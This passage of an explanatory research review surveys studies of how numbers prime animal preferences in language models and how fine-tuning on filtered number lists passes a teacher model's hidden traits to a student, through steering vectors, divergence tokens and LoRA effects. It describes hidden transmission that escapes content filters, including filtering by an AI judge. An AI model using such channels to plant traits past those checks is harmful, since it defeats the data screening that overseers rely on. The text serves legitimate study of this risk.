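| 25% | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.007 | 0.989 |
| 50% | 0.038 | 0.943 | 0.773 | 0.189 |
| 75% | 0.592 | 0.435 | 0.938 | 0.072 |
| about 90% | 0.780 | 0.244 | 0.948 | 0.061 |
| about 97% | 0.974 | 0.031 | 0.984 | 0.020 |

Suppose the score for "owl" is normally 2 with the donor's number and −1 with the recipient's, and the constant is zero. After a swap at half depth, the 8B model's score would be 0.038 × 2 − 0.943 × 1, or about −0.87, which is close to the recipient's score of −1. The 70B model's score would be 0.773 × 2 − 0.189 × 1, or about 1.36, which is much closer to the donor's score of 2.

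In the 8B model, the copied state has almost no effect at half depth because the later layers can still fetch the number from the recipient's own instructions. In the 70B model, most of the relevant information has already arrived by then. With exactly eight layers left, β is 0.592 in the 8B model and 0.948 in the 70B model, so the larger model's extra remaining layers don't fully explain the difference. When Velmurugan shuffled the donor numbers as a control, β stayed close to zero.

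β measures timing and not strength. If "owl" scored 2.0 with one number and 1.9 with another, the number would hardly matter, but β could still be close to 1. Velmurugan argues that if similarity between fixed vectors were the whole explanation, it shouldn't predict behaviour less well in the larger model while donor control grows. That is a weak argument, because an effect can reach the answer position earlier without becoming any larger.

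A third measurement uses the logit lens to check how well each layer's state already predicts the animals' final scores. In both models, this measure reached half of its final value only 72% to 74% of the way through the layers. Together with the patching result, this suggests that at half depth in the 70B model, the state at the last token largely determines how the number will affect the animal, but little of that effect shows up yet when the state is compared with the animal's output vector. Later layers still have to convert it. They might turn it directly into a preference for an animal, or into a preference for the number that also raises the animal's score because their vectors overlap. The experiment can't distinguish between the two.

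### Numbers that a model splits into digits

An explanation based on one vector for "087" does not obviously apply to a model that reads 0, 8 and 7 separately. Velmurugan tested two small models of this kind, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. In these models, the log-probability of a whole number is the sum of the log-probabilities of its digits, each given the ones before it.

For three-digit numbers, the correlation between the two directions of influence was −0.050 in the smaller model and −0.048 in the larger one, compared with 0.109 in Llama 3.1 8B. Scoring only the first digit gave a correlation of about 0.02.

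Mixing numbers of different lengths and averaging the log-probability over the digits does give positive correlations, of 0.097 and 0.233. Length alone can produce them, as an invented example shows. After "My favorite animal is the", a first digit is very unlikely, but once the model has written one digit, another is quite likely to follow, so longer numbers can get a higher average.

| Number | Log-probability of each digit | Sum | Average per digit |
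|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| 412 | −8, −1, −1 | −10 | −3.3 |

The sum correctly makes 412 less likely than 7, but the average makes it look far more likely. If three-digit numbers in the prompt also raise the score of owls slightly more than one-digit numbers do, owls and long numbers will seem correlated even if no particular number is linked to owls. When Velmurugan compared numbers only with others of the same length, the correlations fell to −0.049 and −0.032.

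This appears to conflict with the jump from 1% to 90% for cats that Zur and colleagues report for a Qwen model, but it may not, because their model is several times larger and from an earlier generation, and they looked at selected pairs instead of the average over all numbers. The Qwen3 results also don't prove that splitting numbers into digits removes the effect, since Qwen and Llama differ in their training and architecture too. But if 23 does make cats a more likely answer in a model that has no single token for 23, the link must depend on something other than the output vector of "23".

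### Pairs that appear only after instruction tuning

A base model has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further to follow requests and answer questions. Chauhan and Shah compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B, whose output vectors are nearly the same (correlation 0.979). If overlapping vectors were enough to explain the shift in answers, both versions should respond to numbers in the same way.

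For each animal, the researchers divided its probability after "you love" and a number by its probability with no such instruction, and took the highest ratio among the numbers they tried. The ratio was above 1 for 18 of 20 animals in the instruction-tuned model and for only 1 of 20 in the base model. They also name some of the animals in each category and give these ratios for the tuned model:

| Animal | Highest ratio | When the effect appears |
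|---|---|---|
| Eagles | 499.9 | Only after instruction tuning |
| Hawks | 451.7 | Only after instruction tuning |
| Owls | 156.0 | Only after instruction tuning |
| Zebras | 132.1 | Only after instruction tuning |
| Elephants | 1.9 | In neither version |
| Cats | 1.5 | In neither version |
| Dolphins | 0.9 | In neither version |
| Dogs | 0.1 | In neither version |

Wolves and bears also belong to the first category, animals that respond only after tuning. So do the animals in both famous pairs, 087 with owls and 747 with eagles. Elephants and cats count as unaffected, so the categories must use a stricter cut-off than a ratio of 1. Cats respond very little here, although Zur and colleagues got their most striking result with cats in a different model.

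The simplest explanation is that a base model doesn't treat "you love 087" as an instruction. It may have the same overlap between vectors but nothing that pushes its answer towards 087. Chauhan and Shah also consider a narrower possibility, that tuning creates circuits for expressing preferences and that these activate the overlap. They suggest testing a neutral prompt such as "the number is 087", which shouldn't make the model more likely to answer "owl" if the effect needs a preference. They haven't run that test, and because they changed nothing inside the model, they present their account of the effect's origin as suggestive.

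The large ratios are less impressive than they look because a probability can't exceed 100%. An animal whose probability rises by a factor of 499.9 must have started at 0.2% or less, while one that starts at 30% can rise by a factor of at most 3.3. Animals with low starting probabilities will therefore tend to have the highest ratios, whatever their connection with numbers. Chauhan and Shah found that an animal's starting probability accounted for 70% of the variation in the logarithm of the ratio, but 9% of the variation in the plain difference between the two probabilities.

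In a larger set of 56 animals, they report a ratio above 1 for 52 and a positive difference for 41. A ratio above 1 always means a positive difference, and vice versa, so the two counts can't come from the same comparison, and the lower one is the safer estimate. The baseline is also a problem because a prompt with no instruction differs from "you love 087" in more than the number. Being told to love anything might make a model name an eagle more often. Velmurugan avoids this by comparing 087 with other numbers in the same sentence.

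### Links that may have a meaning

Some pairs may reflect real associations between the number and the animal rather than accidents of geometry. Another commenter on the LessWrong version of *It's Owl in the Numbers* pointed out that a Boeing 747 flies, as does an eagle. The same commenter traced a weak link between owls and 121 to an 1827 book of American birds, in which the snowy owl is on plate 121. A commenter on *Was it owl a dream* read 087 as "OWL" written in look-alike digits, although an 8 doesn't look much like a W.

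Hadley and Gultepe (2026) study transfer through fine-tuning in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, and they call links of this kind semantic. Their example is a cat-loving model that writes more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Non-semantic links come from interference inside a particular model. Trying the same prompt on unrelated models is one way to tell the two kinds apart. Those models were probably all trained on text about aeroplanes and cats, but there is no reason for their output vectors to overlap in the same places by accident.

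The closest thing to this test runs in the other direction, from animals to numbers. Boix-Adsera and Tessler (2026), in *Model Hypnosis*, gave models a list of ten animals and asked whether they preferred 5 or 7. They tried 12,000 random lists on each of 16 open models and fitted a simple formula:

log-odds of one number over the other = constant + effect of the 1st animal + … + effect of the 10th animal

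Log-odds are the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's, so adding effects on this scale multiplies the odds. Suppose a model gives 5 and 7 equal probability, and each animal listed adds 0.5 to the log-odds of 7. One animal raises the probability of 7 from 50% to 62%. Ten add 5, which multiplies the odds by 148 and raises the probability to 99.3%. By listing animals whose effects favoured the same answer, the researchers made Qwen2.5 14B give whichever of the two numbers they chose with a probability of 99.3%.

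The formula also worked for other questions and other irrelevant text, including typing errors and paraphrases in a story about a walk. Across all combinations of model, text and question, it typically explained about three-quarters of the variation between prompts that weren't used to fit it. Irrelevant text also shifted the answers of models that reason before answering. Gemini 3 Flash answered 5 in 99% of cases with one list of animals and in 1% with another. For the commercial models, however, the researchers had picked questions to which the model didn't already give the same answer almost every time.

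Lists that shifted one model's answers usually shifted other models' answers in the same direction, most reliably within a family of models. For lists of animals, this happened significantly more often than chance. That makes associations learned from similar training data a more likely explanation than accidental overlap in one model's vocabulary. Some of these associations are easy to guess. When asked whether it is right to cause one harm to prevent five greater ones, Qwen2.5 32B answered yes after a list including wasps, rats, vipers and locusts, and no after one including penguins, red pandas and humpback whales. What would connect animals with 5 or 7 is harder to guess.

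The study doesn't test single numbers such as 087, so those pairs could still be accidental. But if almost any word in a prompt slightly shifts almost any answer, a search through a thousand numbers should find a few that make owls a more likely answer, which could also explain a result like 12 successes out of 18.

### What would identify the neurons

None of these studies identifies the neurons involved, and no other study appears to do so. Boix-Adsera and Tessler offer no mechanism. Velmurugan says that the patching results don't identify a feature, an attention head or a set of neurons. Each swap replaces the whole residual stream at that position, so it shows only that the information is somewhere in the copied state. Thousands of neurons could have put it there, and attention could have brought it from the position of the number.

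The methods for finding a neuron group would be fairly easy to apply here. Researchers could take two prompts that differ only in the number, only one of which favours cats, and rank neurons by how much they contribute to the difference in the score of "cat", as Arora and colleagues did for singular and plural subjects. They could then run the prompt that favours cats with the highest-ranking neurons set to their values from the other prompt. If the preference for cats disappears but the model still answers correctly when asked which number it loves, those neurons connect the number to the preference. If the model also gets the number wrong, they probably just represent the number.

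Such a search could also find nothing, because if the original explanation is right, the link between 087 and owls is in the output vectors and no neuron has to represent it. The neurons would only push the model towards "087", and the overlap between the two output vectors would make "owl" more likely too in the final multiplication. Researchers could test this by removing from the output vector of "owl" the part that points along the vector of "087". If the prompt about 087 still made owls more likely, the cause would have to be in the layers before the final multiplication.

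## How training on numbers can pass on a preference

A number in the prompt affects a model's answer only while it is there, because the model's weights stay the same. Subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported in 2025, changes the weights. Researchers train a model on lists of numbers written by another model, and the trained model then favours the other model's favourite animal, even in conversations that contain no numbers. There are at least four competing explanations, and the experiments behind them give conflicting results on some basic facts.

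### From an owl-loving teacher to its student

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, largely follow the original procedure:

1. The teacher is a language model with an instruction to love owls. It continues lists such as "378, 232, 489, 550".
2. Software discards every reply that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. The student starts as a copy of the same model without the instruction. The researchers fine-tune it, meaning that they train it further, on 10,000 of the remaining lists.
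4. They ask the student 50 questions about its favourite animal, 100 times each, and count the replies that name an owl.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. In Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, an open model, they found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen, the share of replies naming a cat rose from 9.5% to 39.0%, and the share naming an owl rose from 1.3% to 10.9%. Other training settings gave quite different figures.

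Training can also pass on traits other than a preference for an animal, and can do so through data other than numbers. Cloud and colleagues transferred traits through computer code and written reasoning. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes a student that introduced itself as a pirate captain after training on numbers from a pirate teacher, and another that answered ordinary questions in haiku.

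The lists could contain references to cats that a simple filter would miss. Blank and colleagues therefore had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reject lists with any conceivable link to cats, such as the numbers 99, 97 and 116, which are the character codes for "cat". Training on the remaining lists still passed on the preference.

Training on numbers doesn't produce a particular trait by itself. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) measured how far training on numbers moved the internal representation of unrelated images in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes both text and images, towards images of the teacher's favourite animal or colour. The average shift was 5.44% of the distance between images of other animals or colours and images of the favourite, compared with −0.08% for students whose teacher had no instruction.

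Their results also raise doubts about calling the trait a preference. They trained some students on numbers from a teacher instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named cats 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and 8% for the original model. However, students of teachers that hated owls or the colour crimson almost never named these as their favourites. So a student sometimes acquires the topic without the teacher's attitude to it.

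### Why the two models have to match

A student built on a different base model from its teacher generally doesn't acquire the trait. Chauhan and Shah summarise a theorem by Cloud and colleagues that helps to explain this. If teacher and student start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights towards the teacher's on average, whatever the inputs are.

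An invented model with two weights shows how meaningless data can do this. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The student's weights are (0, 0), and the teacher's have moved to (1, 2). On the arbitrary input (1, −1), the teacher's output is −1 and the student's is 0. A training step of size 0.1 changes the student's weights to (−0.1, 0.1). The first weight has moved away from the teacher's, but the distance between the two sets of weights has fallen from 2.24 to 2.20.

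A deep network behaves this simply only for small changes to its weights. Two networks that start from different random weights may use different neurons for the same task, so training one to copy an output of the other doesn't make the rest of their weights match.

The theorem doesn't directly cover the owl experiment, though. A teacher that gets its trait from an instruction has the same weights as the untrained student, so the student has no different weights to move towards. Training must reproduce the effect of the instruction in some other way.

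Chauhan and Shah tested the theorem's setting in a small image classifier, training all its weights. The network has ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three spare ones. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits using the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same weights, receives only random noise as input, and learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs. Although its digit outputs get no training, it recognised 54.3% of test digits, compared with 10% for guessing. (The paper's introduction says that an owl preference also passed through noise, but that experiment used number lists.)

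A student can learn poorly even from an accurate teacher. When the teacher trained with a learning rate about 30 times higher, it still recognised 94.8% of digits, but its student's accuracy fell to 10.4% because the teacher had moved too far from their shared starting point. Averaging the spare outputs of several teachers with different starting weights also reduced the student's accuracy, from 64.3% with one teacher to 34.8% with two and 19.8% with five, even though the averaged outputs contained about as much information about the digits as before.

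Chauhan and Shah then froze parts of the student. Freezing the first layer reduced accuracy from 42.3% to 15.2%, but freezing the last layer reduced it only to 38.2%. Giving the student a new random last layer reduced accuracy to chance. The student therefore seems to learn mainly in its first layer and to rely on a last layer that already matches the teacher's. Accuracy in the unmodified experiment ranged from 42.3% to 64.3% across sets of runs, so differences of a few points mean little.

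### Which numbers carry the signal

Zur and colleagues use token entanglement to explain the training effect as well as priming. On their account, a student model that learns to write 087 slightly more often also becomes more likely to say "owl".

Schrodi and colleagues (2026) tested this by removing entangled tokens from the training data. Transfer still occurred, according to Blank and colleagues, so the student doesn't need those tokens. Nief and colleagues found clear transfer in Qwen and almost none in Llama 3.1, which is also hard to explain with entangled tokens. Qwen splits numbers into digits, so links between whole numbers and animals should be harder to learn in Qwen than in Llama. However, Blank and colleagues did get some transfer in Llama, so the difference may be partly due to training settings.

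Schrodi and colleagues instead point to divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different favourite animals would write different tokens. Suppose an owl-loving teacher and a cat-loving teacher have both written "412, 5". The next digit helps the student distinguish them only if they would write different digits, such as 3 and 8. Such positions are rare, but when Schrodi and colleagues excluded them from training, most of the transfer disappeared. They also found that training the early layers mattered most.

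This is good evidence about where the signal is in the data, but weaker evidence for any particular mechanism, because almost every explanation predicts that the signal lies where the teachers differ. It also doesn't explain how learning to write one digit instead of another creates a preference for owls.

Two results from Nief and colleagues fit the idea that a few tokens matter. First, the strength of the effect depended much more on which lists the teacher happened to write than on the random seed used in training. Second, cat preferences transferred best when the teacher always wrote its most probable token, but eagle preferences transferred best with more randomness. The researchers suggest that the best sampling method depends on how confident the teacher is. If it gives 4 a probability of 50% and 6 a probability of 45%, its inclination towards 6 shows up over many randomly sampled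 lists, but not if it always writes the most probable digit.

### Learning the direction behind the instruction

Blank and colleagues try to explain the missing step. They think that the instruction to love owls acts like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns to add a similar vector itself. They calculate one vector for the teacher and one for the student:

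teacher's vector = average of (activations with the instruction − activations with a neutral instruction)

student's vector = average of (activations after training − activations before training)

Both averages use the same number prompts, and the second uses the neutral instruction throughout. The directions of the two vectors became more similar during training. When the student trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity with the trait vectors stayed at about 0.1.

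Similar directions could still be a side effect, so the researchers edited the teacher's activations. When they removed the teacher's vector while the teacher was writing its lists, the student acquired almost none of the trait, even though the teacher still had the instruction. When they removed the instruction and added the vector, the student acquired the trait.

They also tested the student's vector by adding it to the untrained model, which then expressed the trait more often. To test whether the trained student's behaviour depends on the vector, they reset its activations along that one direction to their value before training. For example, if training changed a pair of activations from (3, 1) to (5, 2) and the vector points along the first coordinate, this edit gives (3, 2), leaving the rest of what the student learned in place. The edit removed over half of the trait-related behaviour,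 so the vector explains much of the effect but not all. The tests used different layers and strengths, which makes their results hard to compare.

The theory helps predict which traits will transfer. For each of 16 animals, Blank and colleagues steered the untrained model with the teacher's vector and measured how often it named the animal. In Qwen, this rate had a correlation of 0.75 with how often a trained student named the animal. Steering never made the model name raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students didn't learn to prefer them either.

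Even a random vector passes from teacher to student in this way. If researchers steer the teacher with a vector that has no clear meaning, the student learns to imitate the steering without developing a recognisable trait. This could explain how number lists transmit a preference. Adding an owl vector makes the model talk about owls, but it also changes its choice of digits in ways specific to that model. The filter removes text about owls, and the student reproduces the vector from the remaining digits. Another model represents concepts differently, so the same digits wouldn't lead it to an owl vector. In line with this, steering a model with its own trait vector generally helped it predict its own biased numbers, but adding the vectors from OLMo, another open model, made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers.

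Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Subliminal Steering*, where they give the teacher a trained steering vector instead of an instruction. The student's hidden states shifted in the vector's direction, specifically at the layers where they had steered the teacher. They also recovered a closely matching vector from the number lists alone. In their view, the lists contain plenty of signal, and transfer depends on whether training shifts the student's activations enough to overcome its existing preferences.

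It is less clear how training picks out this vector. In the data from a cat-loving teacher, Blank and colleagues found a weak but consistent gradient towards the teacher's vector. They think this gradient has an effect only with optimisers such as Adam, which adjust the step size for each weight. If two weights have gradients of 100 and 0.1, plain gradient descent changes the first a thousand times as much as the second. Adam makes the two changes more nearly equal, so a weak gradient can still have an effect when a few others are much larger. In their experiments, plain gradient descent fitted the numbers about as well as Adam but did not transfer the trait.

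Nief and colleagues, by contrast, report that plain gradient descent produced a similar effect to Adam in their experiments on Qwen. Blank and colleagues tried those settings and couldn't reproduce the result, and neither team has explained the discrepancy.

### Whether the effect depends on LoRA

Nief and colleagues argue that the transfer is an artefact of low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

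W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the width of the thin matrices, and α sets the size of the addition. For a matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts only 64,000. The low rank forces the student to fit the teacher's numbers by changing its weights in only a few directions. Nief and colleagues think a preference for an animal can be one convenient way to do this.

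The table shows how often Qwen's replies named the teacher's favourite animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5% | 10.7% | 39.0% | 12.3% | 10.6% | 1.4% | 1.8% |
| Owl | 1.3% | 0.8% | 10.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 13.5% | 0.9% |
| Wolf | 8.9% | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 10.3% |
| Eagle | 4.7% | 16.6% | 22.8% | 21.1% | 35.3% | 71.9% | 6.5% |

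The effect rises with rank and then falls, peaking at a different rank for each animal. Someone who tested only rank 8 would conclude that cat preferences transfer well and owl preferences poorly. The effect disappears with full fine-tuning.

Rank may not fully explain this pattern. Nief and colleagues list one learning rate for their experiments, but a larger add-on can change the model more in a single step. Some of the decline might come from a learning rate that suits low ranks better than high ones. High-rank training also made the model choose cats less often than it did before training, so it must have changed the answers in other ways.

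The effect also depends on the system prompt. A student trained and tested with Qwen's default system prompt, which begins by naming the model, named eagles in 71.9% of its replies. This fell to 7.9% when the same student was tested without a system prompt and 11.7% when the prompt called it ChatGPT. Students trained at other ranks named eagles about as often under those two conditions, so the training probably had no effect there.

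Nief and colleagues enabled and disabled the add-on at individual token positions to find out which tokens matter. Most of the effect remained when the add-on was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere except there. They then narrowed the effect's location at that word to the MLPs in the first half of the layers. If the system prompt is empty, the effect depends on the formatting tokens that mark the parts of a conversation. These tokens appear in both training and testing.

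They suggest that a name works well because early MLP layers normally retrieve facts about named things, and the new preference may attach to this process. The evidence is mixed. When both training and testing used the ChatGPT prompt, the preference for wolves reached 97.9%, but the preference for owls never exceeded 1.5%. With a prompt of meaningless sentences that contained no such name, the preference for eagles still reached 46.2%.

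### Transfer with all the weights trained

Blank and colleagues agree with Nief and colleagues that full fine-tuning doesn't transfer the trait. They tried it in Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and none of the students showed a stronger preference for the teacher's favourite animal than the original model did. Steering vectors could still pass from teacher to student, but less strongly and less consistently than with LoRA.

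Amjith and colleagues appear to be the only researchers to report such transfer with full fine-tuning of a language model. Qwen3-VL also processes the prompts for an image generator, so the researchers replaced the original language model with students trained on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for cats. For the prompt "My favorite animal," the share of images showing a cat rose by 21.4 percentage points with full fine-tuning and by 9.9 with LoRA. The 95% interval for full fine-tuning was 12.5 to 30.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But this was a small test of two students, one animal and one prompt, and it measured images instead of written answers.

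These students also trained on 100,000 lists, ten times as many as Nief and colleagues used. That could matter, because the shift in Amjith's image representations was only 0.81% with 10,000 lists. The model and the learning rate may matter too. A direct comparison would train Qwen2.5 in full on 100,000 lists, try several learning rates, and ask the usual questions about favourite animals.

The two teams also disagree about high ranks. Amjith and colleagues found that training at rank 8 multiplied the trait's probability by a geometric average of about 48, and training at rank 256 by about 31, a fairly small decline. They measured probabilities, whereas Nief and colleagues counted sampled replies. A rise in an animal's probability from 0.01% to 0.48% is 48-fold but would hardly show up in a count, so the different measures could explain some of the disagreement.

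OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service trains models, so the original GPT results can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA. Chauhan and Shah's classifier shows that a hidden channel can exist without LoRA, but only in a small network trained on a very different task.

### Where the preference might be stored

If token entanglement were the explanation, training would only need to make the student favour certain numbers, without storing anything about owls. Under the steering account, the student does learn a representation of owls, as a direction in the residual stream, but many different weights could produce that direction. The LoRA experiments narrow the location to the early MLP layers, at tokens that appear in both training and testing.

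The steering and LoRA accounts are compatible on this point. An early MLP could add the owl direction at the word "Qwen", and attention could carry it to the answer. Nief and colleagues found some evidence for this when they copied MLP outputs from a trained student into the original model, which had a different system prompt, and the preference appeared. This worked at many token positions but failed at the last one, which suggests that attention has to process the signal first. At ranks below 64, the strongest single direction of change in the add-on's matrices alone reproduced most of the effect.

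Amjith and colleagues found traces of the trait in later layers. Their "weight lens" compares the changes in a student's weights with the directions that represent different words. For each word, its score is

score = sum over matrices of ‖τᵀΔW‖²

where τ is the word's direction and ΔW is the change that training made to a matrix that writes to the residual stream. Without seeing the training data, the lens ranked the trait first among 12,688 English words for 24 of 30 students. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten". The main version of the lens reads layers 24 to 32 of the model's 36. This doesn't contradict the early location that Nief and colleagues found, because a change in the weights can point towards "cat" without being the cause of the answer.

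None of these studies identifies a group of neurons that stores the preference. Nief and colleagues come closest, but their result covers half of the model's MLP layers, which contain a very large number of neurons. In their most specific test, the add-on changed only the output projections, so it altered what the neurons write to the residual stream but not the weights that determine what activates each neuron.

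The weight lens could help narrow the search. For an MLP's output projection, τᵀΔW contains one number per neuron, which shows how much training changed that neuron's push towards the word. Amjith and colleagues sum the squares of these numbers, which hides how the change is distributed across neurons. If three neurons had values of 0.6, 0 and −0.2, the score would be 0.40, and the first neuron would account for 90% of it. Researchers could rank neurons by their value multiplied by their activation, then restore the original output weights of the highest-ranking ones. If that removed the preference while the student still imitated the teacher's numbers, those neurons would matter specifically for the preference.
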